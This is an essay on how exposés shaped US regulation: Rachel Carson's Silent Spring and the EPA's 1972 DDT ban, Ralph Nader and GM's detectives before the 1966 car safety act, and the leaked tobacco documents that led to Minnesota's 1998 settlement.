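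Companies including DuPont, Monsanto, Shell and Dow also hired public relations experts to question Carson's credibility and at times her sanity. Monsanto parodied her opening chapter with a story about a country that starves without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, told CBS viewers in April 1963 that following her advice would return mankind to the Dark Ages. He also cited the Audubon Society's Christmas bird count to claim that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent over two decades. But a raw count also rises when more people take part, and scientists refuted the argument soon after it appeared in a journal in 1964. The industry's later work on DDT resembled the tobacco companies' effort to spread doubt about smoking.

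One fair criticism was that Carson left out the benefits of pesticides. Saylor Academy's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* acknowledges this but adds that her critics could never name a specific error. That claim is too generous to Carson, because the president's scientists were much less sure than she was about DDT and cancer.

The industry's attacks on Carson probably helped her. On July 22, 1962, two months before her book was published, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the industry's anger, according to The Pop History Dig. Reporters can cover a quarrel between a famous author and an industry for months, whereas a warning about residues gives them little to follow up. The chemical companies kept the story in the news, as an opposition party might in a political scandal. They also gave the public a villain, which Carson's account had lacked because the spraying she described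 was lawful.

### The president's scientists

President Kennedy had read the extracts in *The New Yorker*. On August 29, 1962, a reporter asked him whether the government was looking into pesticides. He said it was, and mentioned "Miss Carson's book". He had the President's Science Advisory Committee examine her claims, and its panel reported on May 15, 1963. Kennedy published the report that day and said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations and prepare proposals for Congress.

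The panel credited pesticides with abundant food and the control of malaria and typhus, and thought their use must continue. It found that residues in food shipped across state lines rarely exceeded the legal limits. But it also found that officials accepted weaker evidence for a product's safety than for its effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration had set legal residue limits for four insecticides, including Velsicol's chlordane, although no one had established a dose that left test animals unharmed.

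The panel was harder on the Department of Agriculture, which both registered pesticides and sprayed them. In 1962 the federal government supported spraying more than four million acres, at a cost of about $20 million, and set aside nothing for studying the effects on wildlife. The board that reviewed federal spraying was made up of the departments that did the spraying, and it had never recommended stopping a programme. The panel proposed that the government restrict long-lasting pesticides at once and aim to eliminate those that were also toxic. It remarked that Americans had generally not known that pesticides were toxic until Carson's book appeared.

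Carson and the press treated the report as a vindication, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. The report supported her on wildlife, the food chain and weak regulation, but left the question of cancer open. Even this partial support meant the industry could no longer present the dispute as one nature writer against the scientists.

The next day, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on pesticides. Carson testified on June 4 while seriously ill with breast cancer, and she died in April 1964.

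### From a small amendment to a lawsuit

Within a month of Carson's death, Congress abolished registration "under protest," which had let companies insist on registering and selling pesticides that failed the Department of Agriculture's tests. Labels carried no sign of the department's refusal, so buyers could not tell. The panel had asked for an end to the practice, and the department already agreed that it defeated the purpose of the law. The 1964 amendment also let the Secretary of Agriculture cancel a product's registration, after which the manufacturer had to show that the product was safe.

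The amendment did not itself ban any pesticide, and the department used its new power sparingly. Between late 1967 and the spring of 1969 it cancelled the use of DDT against houseflies and cockroaches and on some crops, including cabbage and lettuce. Three more official reports, one in 1965 and two in 1969, repeated the 1963 panel's recommendation that the government phase out DDT. Some states went further, and by the EPA's count in 1975, eight had outlawed DDT except in emergencies and eighteen had limited it.

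The Environmental Defense Fund pressed the government for a decision on DDT. Scientists on Long Island and a lawyer had founded it in 1967, after going to court to stop their county from spraying DDT on its marshes. On October 31, 1969, it and several older conservation groups petitioned the Secretary to cancel every registration of DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. He cancelled some uses and invited comments on the rest, but did not answer the request for suspension, so the fund sued. In a February 1970 letter, the Environmental Defense Fund (1970) warned scientists that the suit might fail and urged them to write to the department so that it would not hear mainly from manufacturers.

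The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in May 1970 that the Secretary's silence on suspending DDT amounted to a refusal, which judges could review. Its more important ruling came on January 7, 1971. The Secretary had conceded in his findings that large doses of DDT had caused cancer in test animals and that nobody knew what small doses did to people, but he wanted to keep studying the question before acting. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, Bazelon (1971) held that Congress had left him no such choice in 1964. Once he saw a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, he had to issue cancellation notices, and the manufacturer then had to answer the question in a public hearing.

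Because it was uncertain whether DDT caused cancer, this rule mattered more than any single piece of evidence. The fund could start the legal process by showing serious doubt about DDT's safety, without proving that it made people ill, and the department had already admitted such doubt.

By then the department no longer regulated pesticides. President Nixon had created the EPA, which took over that job on December 2, 1970, and had no spraying programmes to defend. Eight days after the court's ruling, the EPA issued notices cancelling all the remaining uses of DDT. Ruckelshaus declined to suspend sales in the meantime. When the court told him to reconsider, he reached the same conclusion (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), so companies went on selling DDT until the process ended.

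### The examiner and the administrator

Thirty-one companies that sold DDT products demanded a hearing. It ran from August 1971 to March 1972 and produced 9,312 pages of testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The Department of Agriculture took part in support of DDT.

The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, found for the companies on April 25, 1972. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and did not cause birth defects, and he recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture called essential. Ruckelshaus overruled him seven weeks later.

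Ruckelshaus and his own judge, Sweeney, disagreed mainly about how to weigh the facts on DDT. *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), a blog post that compares the two men's documents, points out that Sweeney did find DDT harmful to wildlife but thought its value as a pesticide outweighed the harm. Sweeney also seems to have accepted that substitutes existed. Defenders of DDT have complained ever since the ban that Ruckelshaus ignored Sweeney, but the documents do not support that, and Ruckelshaus explained his reasons at length.

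In *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, Ruckelshaus (1972) based his conclusions about cancer on experiments in which mice fed large amounts of DDT developed tumours. Most of the cancer researchers who testified thought this made DDT a potential human carcinogen. The companies cited studies of volunteers and of factory workers who had absorbed far more than the public. Ruckelshaus answered that none of the feeding studies had lasted long enough to detect cancer, which can take decades to appear, and that nobody could compare exposed people with unexposed ones because everybody had been exposed. He called the possibility that DDT causes cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable", but still considered it a warning, though not a reason to panic.

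He thought the damage to wildlife was much better established. By then, researchers had found that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thinned the eggshells of certain birds. They had produced the effect in the laboratory and compared wild eggs with museum specimens collected before DDT came into use.

His decision depended on whether farmers had substitutes. About 86 per cent of the DDT that Americans still used went on cotton, but growers sprayed it on only 38 per cent of their cotton acreage, and other insecticides worked at a similar cost. A small and uncertain risk was not worth running when farmers did not need the chemical. If nothing else had killed boll weevils, he might well have kept DDT despite the same evidence on cancer.

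The main substitute, methyl parathion, was far more poisonous to the people who applied it, so Ruckelshaus delayed the ban until December 31, 1972, to give officials time to train them. He still allowed DDT for disease control by public health officials, quarantine work, and prescription lice treatments, and he did not restrict exports. Growers of green peppers on the Delmarva Peninsula, onions, and stored sweet potatoes could ask for more time if they produced evidence. The EPA cancelled the last farm registrations in April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*, 1973). The industry sued to overturn Ruckelshaus's order and the Environmental Defense Fund sued to extend it, but the appeals court upheld it that December.

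Ruckelshaus had already banned DDT under the old pesticide law, as amended in 1964, when Congress passed the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act in October 1972. The ban did not inspire the new law, since the Senate's agriculture committee had approved the bill a week before his order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1971* (1972) records a hearing on the bill the morning after the order. The act gave the EPA authority over how people used a pesticide after buying it, which the 1963 panel had noted the government lacked. It also allowed emergency exemptions. The EPA granted one in 1974 to let the Forest Service spray DDT on moths in the Northwest, but the next year it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton.

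### What else moved policy

Use of DDT in the United States peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before *Silent Spring*. The Department of Agriculture had begun cutting its own spraying in 1958. By the early 1970s, domestic use was just under 12 million pounds a year by the EPA's figures, though the Department of Agriculture put it at about 25 million for 1970. By either figure, most of the decline came before the ban. The EPA attributed the decline to insect resistance, better pesticides, public concern and new government restrictions. Carson could have influenced only the last two directly. Only one American company, Montrose, still made the basic chemical in 1971, so the ban threatened far fewer profits than it would have in 1962.

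Some of the public's worry had other sources. In November 1959, just before Thanksgiving, the government warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. In July 1962, between the *New Yorker* extracts and the book, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had left thousands of babies with malformed limbs, and that one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the U.S. market. Carson herself compared thalidomide to pesticides. Like Sinclair's readers, many of Carson's already half suspected the truth. Other writers had warned about pesticides before her, but few people had noticed.

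Congress passed a stronger drug law that October, less than three months after the thalidomide story broke, because the victims were visible and Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill waiting. Carson had neither a pending bill nor photographs of patients.

By 1970 the politics had changed too. An oil well had blown out off Santa Barbara the year before, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April. The new agency wanted to show it would act. *Early history of EPA* (2015) credits the ban with strengthening the activist image Ruckelshaus wanted while doing only tolerable political damage.

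Carson's influence is clearest in the early steps. Her book led Kennedy to commission the panel, the panel called for the 1964 amendment, and the court based its 1971 ruling on that amendment. Ruckelshaus began his account of the case with her book. Without the book, insect resistance and better chemicals would probably have continued to shrink the market for DDT, but cotton growers could have kept using it for years. People who kept working on the issue long after the first alarm had faded brought the lawsuits that turned a general worry into a binding rule.

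### DDT and malaria

In 1971 Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked at American Cyanamid, predicted that a ban would turn the world against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and cause deaths. Conservative and libertarian writers later extended this argument, accusing Carson of killing millions of Africans. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) claims that the ban killed more people than Hitler. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group, set up the website RachelWasWrong.org.

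The dates and terms of the ban count heavily against this claim. Ruckelshaus exempted exports and disease control, and he wrote that the EPA would not presume to regulate other countries' needs. The World Health Organization had given up its goal of eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969, three years before the ban. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant, partly because farmers had sprayed so much DDT on crops, and Carson had warned about resistance in 1962. She did not ask for an end to all insecticides. Her critics often cite Sri Lanka, where recorded cases rose from 17 in 1963 to more than half a million in a later epidemic, but its government had stopped spraying because the disease had almost disappeared.

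The critics have some evidence for a narrower claim. DDT still works in many places when health workers spray small amounts on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. South Africa replaced it with another class of insecticide in 1996. A mosquito resistant to the substitute returned, and recorded malaria cases passed 60,000 in 2000. The country brought DDT back that year and cases fell steeply, though it also introduced a better malaria drug at about the same time. Some aid donors were reluctant to pay for DDT, probably partly because of its reputation.

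Carson's defenders sometimes overstate their case as well. The Environment & Society Portal describes DDT as banned only in the United States, but many other countries have banned it. A treaty signed in Stockholm in 2001 restricts it worldwide, with an exception for controlling insects that carry disease. The World Health Organization publicly backed indoor spraying with DDT in 2006.

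## Unsafe at Any Speed and the 1966 car safety law

Rachel Carson could not say how many people pesticides would kill, but the number of people killed by cars was well known. Cars killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965 and had killed 1.5 million between 1900 and 1964, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). The National Safety Council, a private body that campaigned for careful driving, even published forecasts of deaths on holiday weekends. But people died one or two at a time, all over the country and throughout the year, so no single crash could become a focusing event.

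Most officials blamed drivers for accidents. Car companies had long held that bad driving and bad roads were the cause, and the states, which made nearly all vehicle rules, accepted this view. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law. Traffic deaths rose from 38,091 in 1961 to 47,700 in 1964, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). Deaths per mile driven had also started to rise, after falling by more than half since 1940.

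In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published on November 30, 1965, the young lawyer Ralph Nader blamed car designers for the dangers of American cars. Less than ten months later, the United States had its first general car safety law. The way General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, treated Nader had much more to do with the law's passage than the book did.

### What Nader claimed

Nader opened the book with the Chevrolet Corvair, a small GM car with its engine at the back. On the 1960 to 1963 models, each rear wheel sat on a half-axle that pivoted only at its inner end. In a hard turn the outer wheel could tuck under the car and suddenly lose its grip, which swung the tail out and could roll the car over. Nader called the Corvair a "one-car accident". He accused GM of saving money on parts that would have steadied the car and relying on owners to keep the front tyres much softer than the rear ones.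 People had already filed more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair when he wrote the book, according to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*. By March 1966 GM had won two of them, lost one and settled one.

The rest of the book applied to every car on the road. Crash-injury researchers distinguished the collision between a car and whatever it hits from a "second collision" a moment later, when the people inside strike the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. A designer can make the second collision much less deadly without preventing the first. The insurer Liberty Mutual had spent $250,000 over ten years on a project with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to show how. Their 1961 prototype had 24 major safety features, including a rollover bar.

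This idea separated the question of who caused a crash from the question of why people died in it. Nader told senators that even drivers who were drunk or looking out of the window should have "a second line of defense". The idea also made regulation look practical, because four companies built most of the cars, while the government could not supervise everyone who drove the country's roughly 90 million vehicles.

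Nader had said much of this in a magazine article in April 1959. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, published a similar article the same month. Moynihan then joined the Labor Department and hired Nader as a consultant, and Nader wrote a long report on road safety that hardly anyone noticed. The book did better and sold steadily, but it was not a sensation, and most of the press was not yet pursuing the story.

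The National Safety Council published a rebuttal called "Unfair at Any Rate". Nader had accused the council of blaming drivers to please the car industry. The council replied that the industry and related businesses paid for only about 14 per cent of its work on traffic accidents. It also complained that Nader had not discussed whether people would wear seat belts, without which safer designs could not have their full effect. This was a good objection to both the book and the law.

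### The detectives

Shortly before the book appeared, GM had a Washington law firm hire Vincent Gillen, a former FBI agent who ran a detective agency in New York. Gillen and his agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives, pretending that an employer was considering him for a job. They asked why he was still unmarried at 32 and whether, as the son of Lebanese immigrants, he disliked Jews. Nader also reported harassing phone calls and said that two young women had approached him, which he believed were attempts to compromise him. GM and Gillen denied using women as bait.

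Nader testified on February 10, 1966, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff, the Connecticut senator who had held the pesticide hearings three years earlier. The next day, two men followed Nader into a Senate office building. A guard became suspicious, and a police lieutenant told the men to leave. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a Federal Highway Administration history, reports that the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, began telling Ribicoff the news by saying, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

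In early March the *New Republic* and the *New York Times* reported that GM was behind the detectives. On March 9 the company admitted to a "routine investigation" into whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair, and denied harassing him. Ribicoff suspected GM of trying to intimidate a Senate witness and called its president, James Roche, to testify on March 22.

The nationally televised hearing lasted six hours. Roche said he had not known about the investigation, took responsibility for it and apologised to Nader and the senators. Time reported that he ended by promising that GM would no longer investigate critics of its products. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had found nothing against him. The publicity made the book a best-seller.

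Carson had waited eight months for the president's scientists to confirm part of what she had written. GM confirmed within days of the first reports that it had investigated Nader, and two weeks later its president, Roche, apologised on television. He apologised only for the detectives, conceded nothing about the cars, and entered a statement defending the Corvair into the record that day. The public now knew that GM had spied on a critic, and many people probably concluded that he was right about the cars.

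Nader sued GM that November. During the case it emerged that Gillen had secretly recorded the lawyer who hired him. On the recording the lawyer said GM wanted to find something on Nader, "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". Roche had told the senators that the company had no interest in Nader's politics or personal habits. In 1970 New York's highest court considered Nader's privacy claims in *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (Fuld, 1970). It held that wiretapping could violate the right to privacy and that overzealous surveillance sometimes could, according to Casebriefs' *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, a summary for law students. GM settled that August for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Nader promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring GM.

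### What was ready before the scandal

Ribicoff had opened his inquiry into the government's role in traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before the book came out. The subcommittee held 11 hearings in a year. Nader advised it without pay while he was finishing the book, so the book and the inquiry drew on the same research.

The government had also begun to set standards for its own cars. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, had been trying since the 1950s to make federal agencies buy only cars with adequate safety equipment. The House passed his bill in 1959 and again in 1962, but the Senate did not agree until 1964. On June 30, 1965, the General Services Administration, which buys goods for the government, published 17 standards for the 1967 cars it would buy. They included requirements for padded dashboards, door latches, double braking systems, safety glass and steering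 columns that absorb the force of a crash. Nader complained that officials had let the car companies' engineers comment on the drafts until they were printed, and that the standards mostly endorsed equipment already sold as options. Even so, they gave Congress an official list of what a safer car needed.

President Lyndon Johnson announced in January 1966 that he would propose a road safety law, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* supported federal action in editorials. He sent Congress his bill on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The 1964 election had given Democrats their largest House majority since 1936. Some kind of federal car safety law was therefore likely in 1966 even if GM had not hired detectives. Its supporters were in a better position than Senator Beveridge in 1906, who had to start drafting a meat bill after he read *The Jungle*.

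### How the bill grew stronger

Johnson's bill allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for cars but did not require him to. Ribicoff thought this far too slow. He asked whether the country would watch 50 million more cars leave the factories without any safety regulation.

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearings on the bill, published as *Traffic safety* (1966), ran from March 16 to April 6, and Roche apologized while they were under way. Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for the trade paper *Automotive News*, described how the industry's position shifted. At first it wanted no bill. Then it proposed letting the states write the standards through a joint commission, with only optional powers for the Secretary. After the headlines about the detectives and defective cars, it asked for mandatory standards at the House hearings, though it still wanted the states' commission to play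 a large part.

Ribicoff had prompted the headlines about defects by asking the car companies in April for the notices they had sent out about faults. GM's notices covered millions of cars built since 1960, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Two Million Cars Claimed Defective*, and Chrysler was checking 16,700 new cars to find 250 faulty ones. This news could make readers worry about their own cars even if they did not care how GM had treated Nader.

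The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 on June 24. The House passed a tougher version in August, also unanimously. Kahn thought the House had strengthened it to avoid looking as if it had sold out to the industry. Members of both chambers then reconciled the texts, generally keeping the stronger provisions. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9. Two years earlier, the Senate had made a trade over a bill on fishermen's medical care to get a law that covered only the government's own cars.

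The scandal probably turned an optional power into a duty with deadlines. It is hard to say how much the detectives contributed to that, because the defect notices came out only weeks later and Ribicoff had wanted a stronger law all along. Nader also had some influence before the scandal. Kahn thought Johnson's original bill was firmer than Ribicoff's earlier proposal because Nader had already roused the public.

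### What the law required

The act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first safety standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. It defined them as performance standards that protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents resulting from a car's design, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. The second part of that definition covered the second collision. Companies could not sell a new car that failed a standard, and inspectors could enter their factories. Each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, capped at $400,000 for a related series, a trivial sum for GM.

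Manufacturers also had to tell buyers, dealers and the government about safety defects. They did not have to repair the defects free of charge until Congress amended the law in 1974.

The early standards called for lap and shoulder belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns, stronger door latches and dual braking systems. Almost all of these were on the 1965 purchasing list in some form, and officials could hardly have met the first deadline if they had started from scratch. The Department of Transportation took over the work in 1967, and in 1970 Congress gave the agency in charge its present name, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

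### Whether Nader was right about the Corvair

In September 1970, at Nader's urging, the government began testing a 1963 Corvair against a later Corvair with a redesigned suspension, a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. The result, NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972), went against him. The agency concluded that the early Corvair's handling in a sharp turn did not create an "abnormal potential for loss of control", according to *This Day In History*. Three independent engineers reviewed the work and agreed that the car had no safety defect. Nader attacked the study in a letter to the Senate, which he gave to the press the day before publication, as a Corvair club recalls in *Unsafe at Any Speed?*

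Corvair owners regard the 1972 NHTSA report as a complete acquittal, while Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* argues that it was much less clear. The agency found the car "at least as good" as some of its contemporaries, in a passage quoted on the enthusiasts' page *Corvair Handling and Stability*. One of those contemporaries, the Volkswagen, used the same type of rear axle. The comparison calls for some caution, because the Corvair could match other cars that handled badly and still handle badly itself. But Nader had presented the Corvair as exceptionally dangerous, and the tests did not support that.

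The finding came six years after the act and three years after GM had stopped making the car. It did little to weaken the case for the law, which covered every new car and whose early standards came mostly from research on the second collision. Sinclair's story about the rats had also failed to hold up, and the meat law had survived.

### Whether the law saved lives

Traffic deaths kept rising after 1966 and reached a record 54,589 in 1972. They fell by almost 9,000 in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo had made petrol scarce and Congress had effectively imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Americans were also driving more every year, and older cars without the new equipment stayed on the road for years. The totals alone are therefore not enough to judge whether the standards worked.

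Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that the law's safety standards had not reduced road deaths. In his view, drivers who are better protected in a crash drive faster because doing so is less risky for them. They get shorter journeys, but the extra speed offsets some of the added protection and puts pedestrians in more danger. To test this, Peltzman estimated how death rates before the law had varied with factors such as income, speed, drinking and the number of young drivers, and used the results to project deaths up to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required equipment, but Peltzman found that actual deaths were about as high as his projection. It appeared that the standards had saved some people inside cars, while more pedestrians had died.

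His critics challenged his data and his method. The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's count of victims outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing for reasons unrelated to safer cars. Robertson later compared cars of different ages on the road in the same years and found that those built to the federal standards had lower death rates among their occupants, with no sign of extra pedestrian deaths. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber reworked Peltzman's figures and found that his result depended heavily on the form of his equations. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws and found that wearing belts saved lives without making drivers more dangerous to others, though it saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

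Some drivers surely do respond as Peltzman described, but the evidence does not support his stronger claim that their response cancelled out the law's whole benefit. His method also relied heavily on a short series of annual totals, so any change after 1965 that he had left out would look like an effect of the law.

Estimates of the lives saved vary widely. According to the Levin Center, the Center for Auto Safety, which Nader helped to found, put the figure at more than 3.5 million between 1966 and 2014. The group seems to have credited the law with the entire fall in deaths per mile, even though that rate had already more than halved between 1940 and 1962 without federal standards. Nader had told Ribicoff's subcommittee that deaths per mile were a biased measure of progress.

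The official figure is much lower. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that safety technologies covered by the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The agency was assessing its own rules, but it based the estimate on studies of how cars with and without each technology fared in real crashes. Peltzman's objection still partly applies, because such comparisons can miss crashes that happen only because drivers feel safer.

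Manufacturers would have fitted some of this equipment anyway. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), an NHTSA study, separates what companies installed voluntarily from what the rules made them install, and attributes 63 per cent of the net monetary benefits to the rules. It also attributes part of the growth in benefits to far more drivers wearing the belts that cars have had since the 1960s. In 1984 New York became the first state to require belt use.

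## The leaked tobacco papers and the turn to the courts

Congress passed a car safety law less than ten months after Ralph Nader published his book. It did not pass a comparable law on cigarettes, giving a federal agency general authority over tobacco, until 2009, 45 years after the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In the 1990s two insiders exposed what the cigarette companies had privately known, and the first results came from lawsuits.

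Congress's early tobacco laws were weak. From 1966 each pack had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous", but the same law stopped other authorities from requiring a stronger one. A second law banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from 1971. Congress then exempted tobacco from its new laws on controlled drugs, consumer products and toxic chemicals.

The leaked papers let Americans compare what the tobacco companies had known with what they had told customers, juries and Congress. Revealing that smoking was dangerous could not have caused a scandal in the 1990s, because every pack already carried a warning.

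### Why smokers kept losing

Sick smokers began suing the companies in 1954, and for forty years the industry paid them nothing. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), in *Decades of Deceit*, attribute this largely to the industry's success in hiding its internal papers. They represented Minnesota against the companies, so they had an interest in that explanation, but they support it with striking examples.

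In 1960 a jury rejected a claim by the family of a smoker named Lartigue, and the trial judge was sure that the jurors had not believed cigarettes caused his cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for the company and written that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. Three British scientists who visited the American tobacco companies in 1958 reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

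After 1964 the companies changed their defence, arguing that everybody knew the risks and smokers had freely chosen to take them. The warning that Congress required on each pack helped them make this case. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law blocked smokers from claiming that the companies should have given stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969. The Court still allowed smokers to sue for deliberate false statements and for conspiracy to hide the facts, but those claims required evidence from inside the companies.

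The companies made such evidence very expensive to get. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money. In 1970 another industry lawyer, David Hardy, had told Brown & Williamson that if a smoker could prove a company knew its product was dangerous, the effect on judge and jury "would undoubtedly be devastating".

### The paralegal's copies

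Merrell Williams, a former drama teacher, took a $9-an-hour job in 1988 with a Louisville law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, the third-largest cigarette company. He sorted company records for use in smokers' lawsuits. Over four years he smuggled out thousands of pages, some in the lining of his overcoat and some under an old corset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013).

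Williams tried an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor, but for a long time nobody would use the papers. After the firm laid him off in 1992, his lawyer asked Brown & Williamson for $2.5 million. The company obtained a court order that temporarily barred Williams from discussing the papers, even with that lawyer.

The politics changed in February 1994, when David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced that his agency might regulate cigarettes as drugs. On April 14 a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman questioned the heads of seven tobacco companies under oath. Representative Ron Wyden asked each man whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said it was not, according to the transcript in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998). James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said only that cigarettes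 did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction".

Williams had by then found Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had grown rich suing asbestos companies. In May, Scruggs and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew the papers to Washington in Scruggs's jet and gave them to Waxman. Newspapers soon quoted a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," he had written. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine." A few weeks before the papers reached Waxman, Thomas Sandefur, the company's chief executive, had told his subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive.

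The Justice Department investigated the seven men for perjury but charged none of them. They had testified about what they believed, so a prosecutor would have had to prove that a defendant did not believe his own answer. The testimony did much more damage in the press, which could print it beside the memo.

On May 12 a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The return address named "Mr. Butts", a talking cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Glantz recalls in Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* that Brown & Williamson later demanded that the university surrender the "stolen" documents. By claiming them as its property, the company all but confirmed that they were genuine. The California courts refused to order their return, and in July 1995 the university put the papers online.

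That month the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a set of articles by Glantz and his colleagues. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) concluded that Brown & Williamson and its British parent had known for more than thirty years that nicotine was addictive. Company lawyers had also steered scientists away from some lines of research, which suggests the companies did not really doubt that smoking was harmful.

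*AMA rewrites tobacco history* (1995), a commentary in the *Lancet*, objected that the press had reported most of this a year before. Others dismissed the articles as "little more than a cherry-picking exercise", according to India Environment Portal's *The tobacco battle*. Both complaints had some merit, because Williams had chosen which pages to take and the professors had then chosen which to quote. Nobody could settle whether the documents had been cherry-picked until a court forced the companies to open the rest of their files.

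### Wigand and CBS

Most of the documents Glantz studied dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so the companies could treat them as history. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company dismissed him in 1993, could describe more recent practices, but he had signed an agreement to keep the company's secrets.

In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS held it back that November because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. In August, ABC had apologised to Philip Morris to end a $10 billion libel suit over a report on nicotine. Weiner (1996), in *The cigarette papers*, complained that reporters covered the CBS affair as a quarrel among the network's journalists and neglected the industry's power over the news.

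In late November, Mississippi's lawyers took Wigand's sworn testimony for the state's lawsuit. The *Wall Street Journal* published it in January 1996. CBS, which now had less to fear, broadcast parts of the interview that month and a full report in February. Wigand called the cigarette a "delivery device for nicotine" and said that Sandefur had not told Congress the truth. Brown & Williamson gave reporters a dossier of about 500 pages attacking his character, but the *Journal* checked it and found little support for many of the charges.

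### How concealment won cases

Mike Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer, had suggested in 1993 that the state sue for the money it spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. Moore filed the suit in May 1994. The legal theory therefore predated the leak, much as Senator Ribicoff's inquiry into car safety had begun before General Motors hired its detectives. The companies could no longer simply blame the plaintiff, because a state had never chosen to smoke. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* credits the theory with shifting attention away from the individual smoker.

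The states still had to show that the companies had done something wrong, since selling cigarettes was legal and the government had dictated the warning. Evidence of concealment let them show this, because a company that knows its product is addictive and denies it can be liable for fraud even if the product is lawful. Lawyers suing social media and oil companies have since built cases on internal documents in much the same way.

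The same evidence weakened the argument that smoking was a free choice, as the industry's advisers had foreseen. An official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations body, passed on a law firm's advice in a memo: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'".

The leaked papers also helped the states get more documents. A company can normally keep its communications with its lawyers secret, and the tobacco companies had run much of their research through lawyers. But a court can set that protection aside if a client uses legal advice to commit a crime or fraud. In 1954 the companies had publicly promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to support research into smoking. Minnesota, which sued in August 1994, argued that they had then used lawyers to bury the results. The judge agreed that the state had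 enough evidence for the exception to apply.

### Minnesota opens the files

From the start, Minnesota's lawyers concentrated on obtaining the tobacco companies' documents. Walburn's *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999) reports that the companies objected to almost every request and claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". They appealed 18 times, according to The Royal Gazette's *The archive that exposed Big Tobacco*. The state eventually obtained about 35 million pages, though the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts the total at 27 million. Many were worthless, including thousands about tobacco beetles.

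Minnesota's was the only state lawsuit to go to trial before a settlement. When company witnesses denied that cigarettes were addictive, the state's lawyers produced memos in which company scientists had said they were. Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified that he did not know whether anybody had died from smoking. During the trial, the Supreme Court refused to stop the release of about 40,000 documents that the companies had claimed were privileged.

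On May 8, 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate, the companies settled for $6.6 billion. They also agreed to take down their billboards in Minnesota, disband the Council for Tobacco Research and keep the documents open to the public. The companies said they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008).

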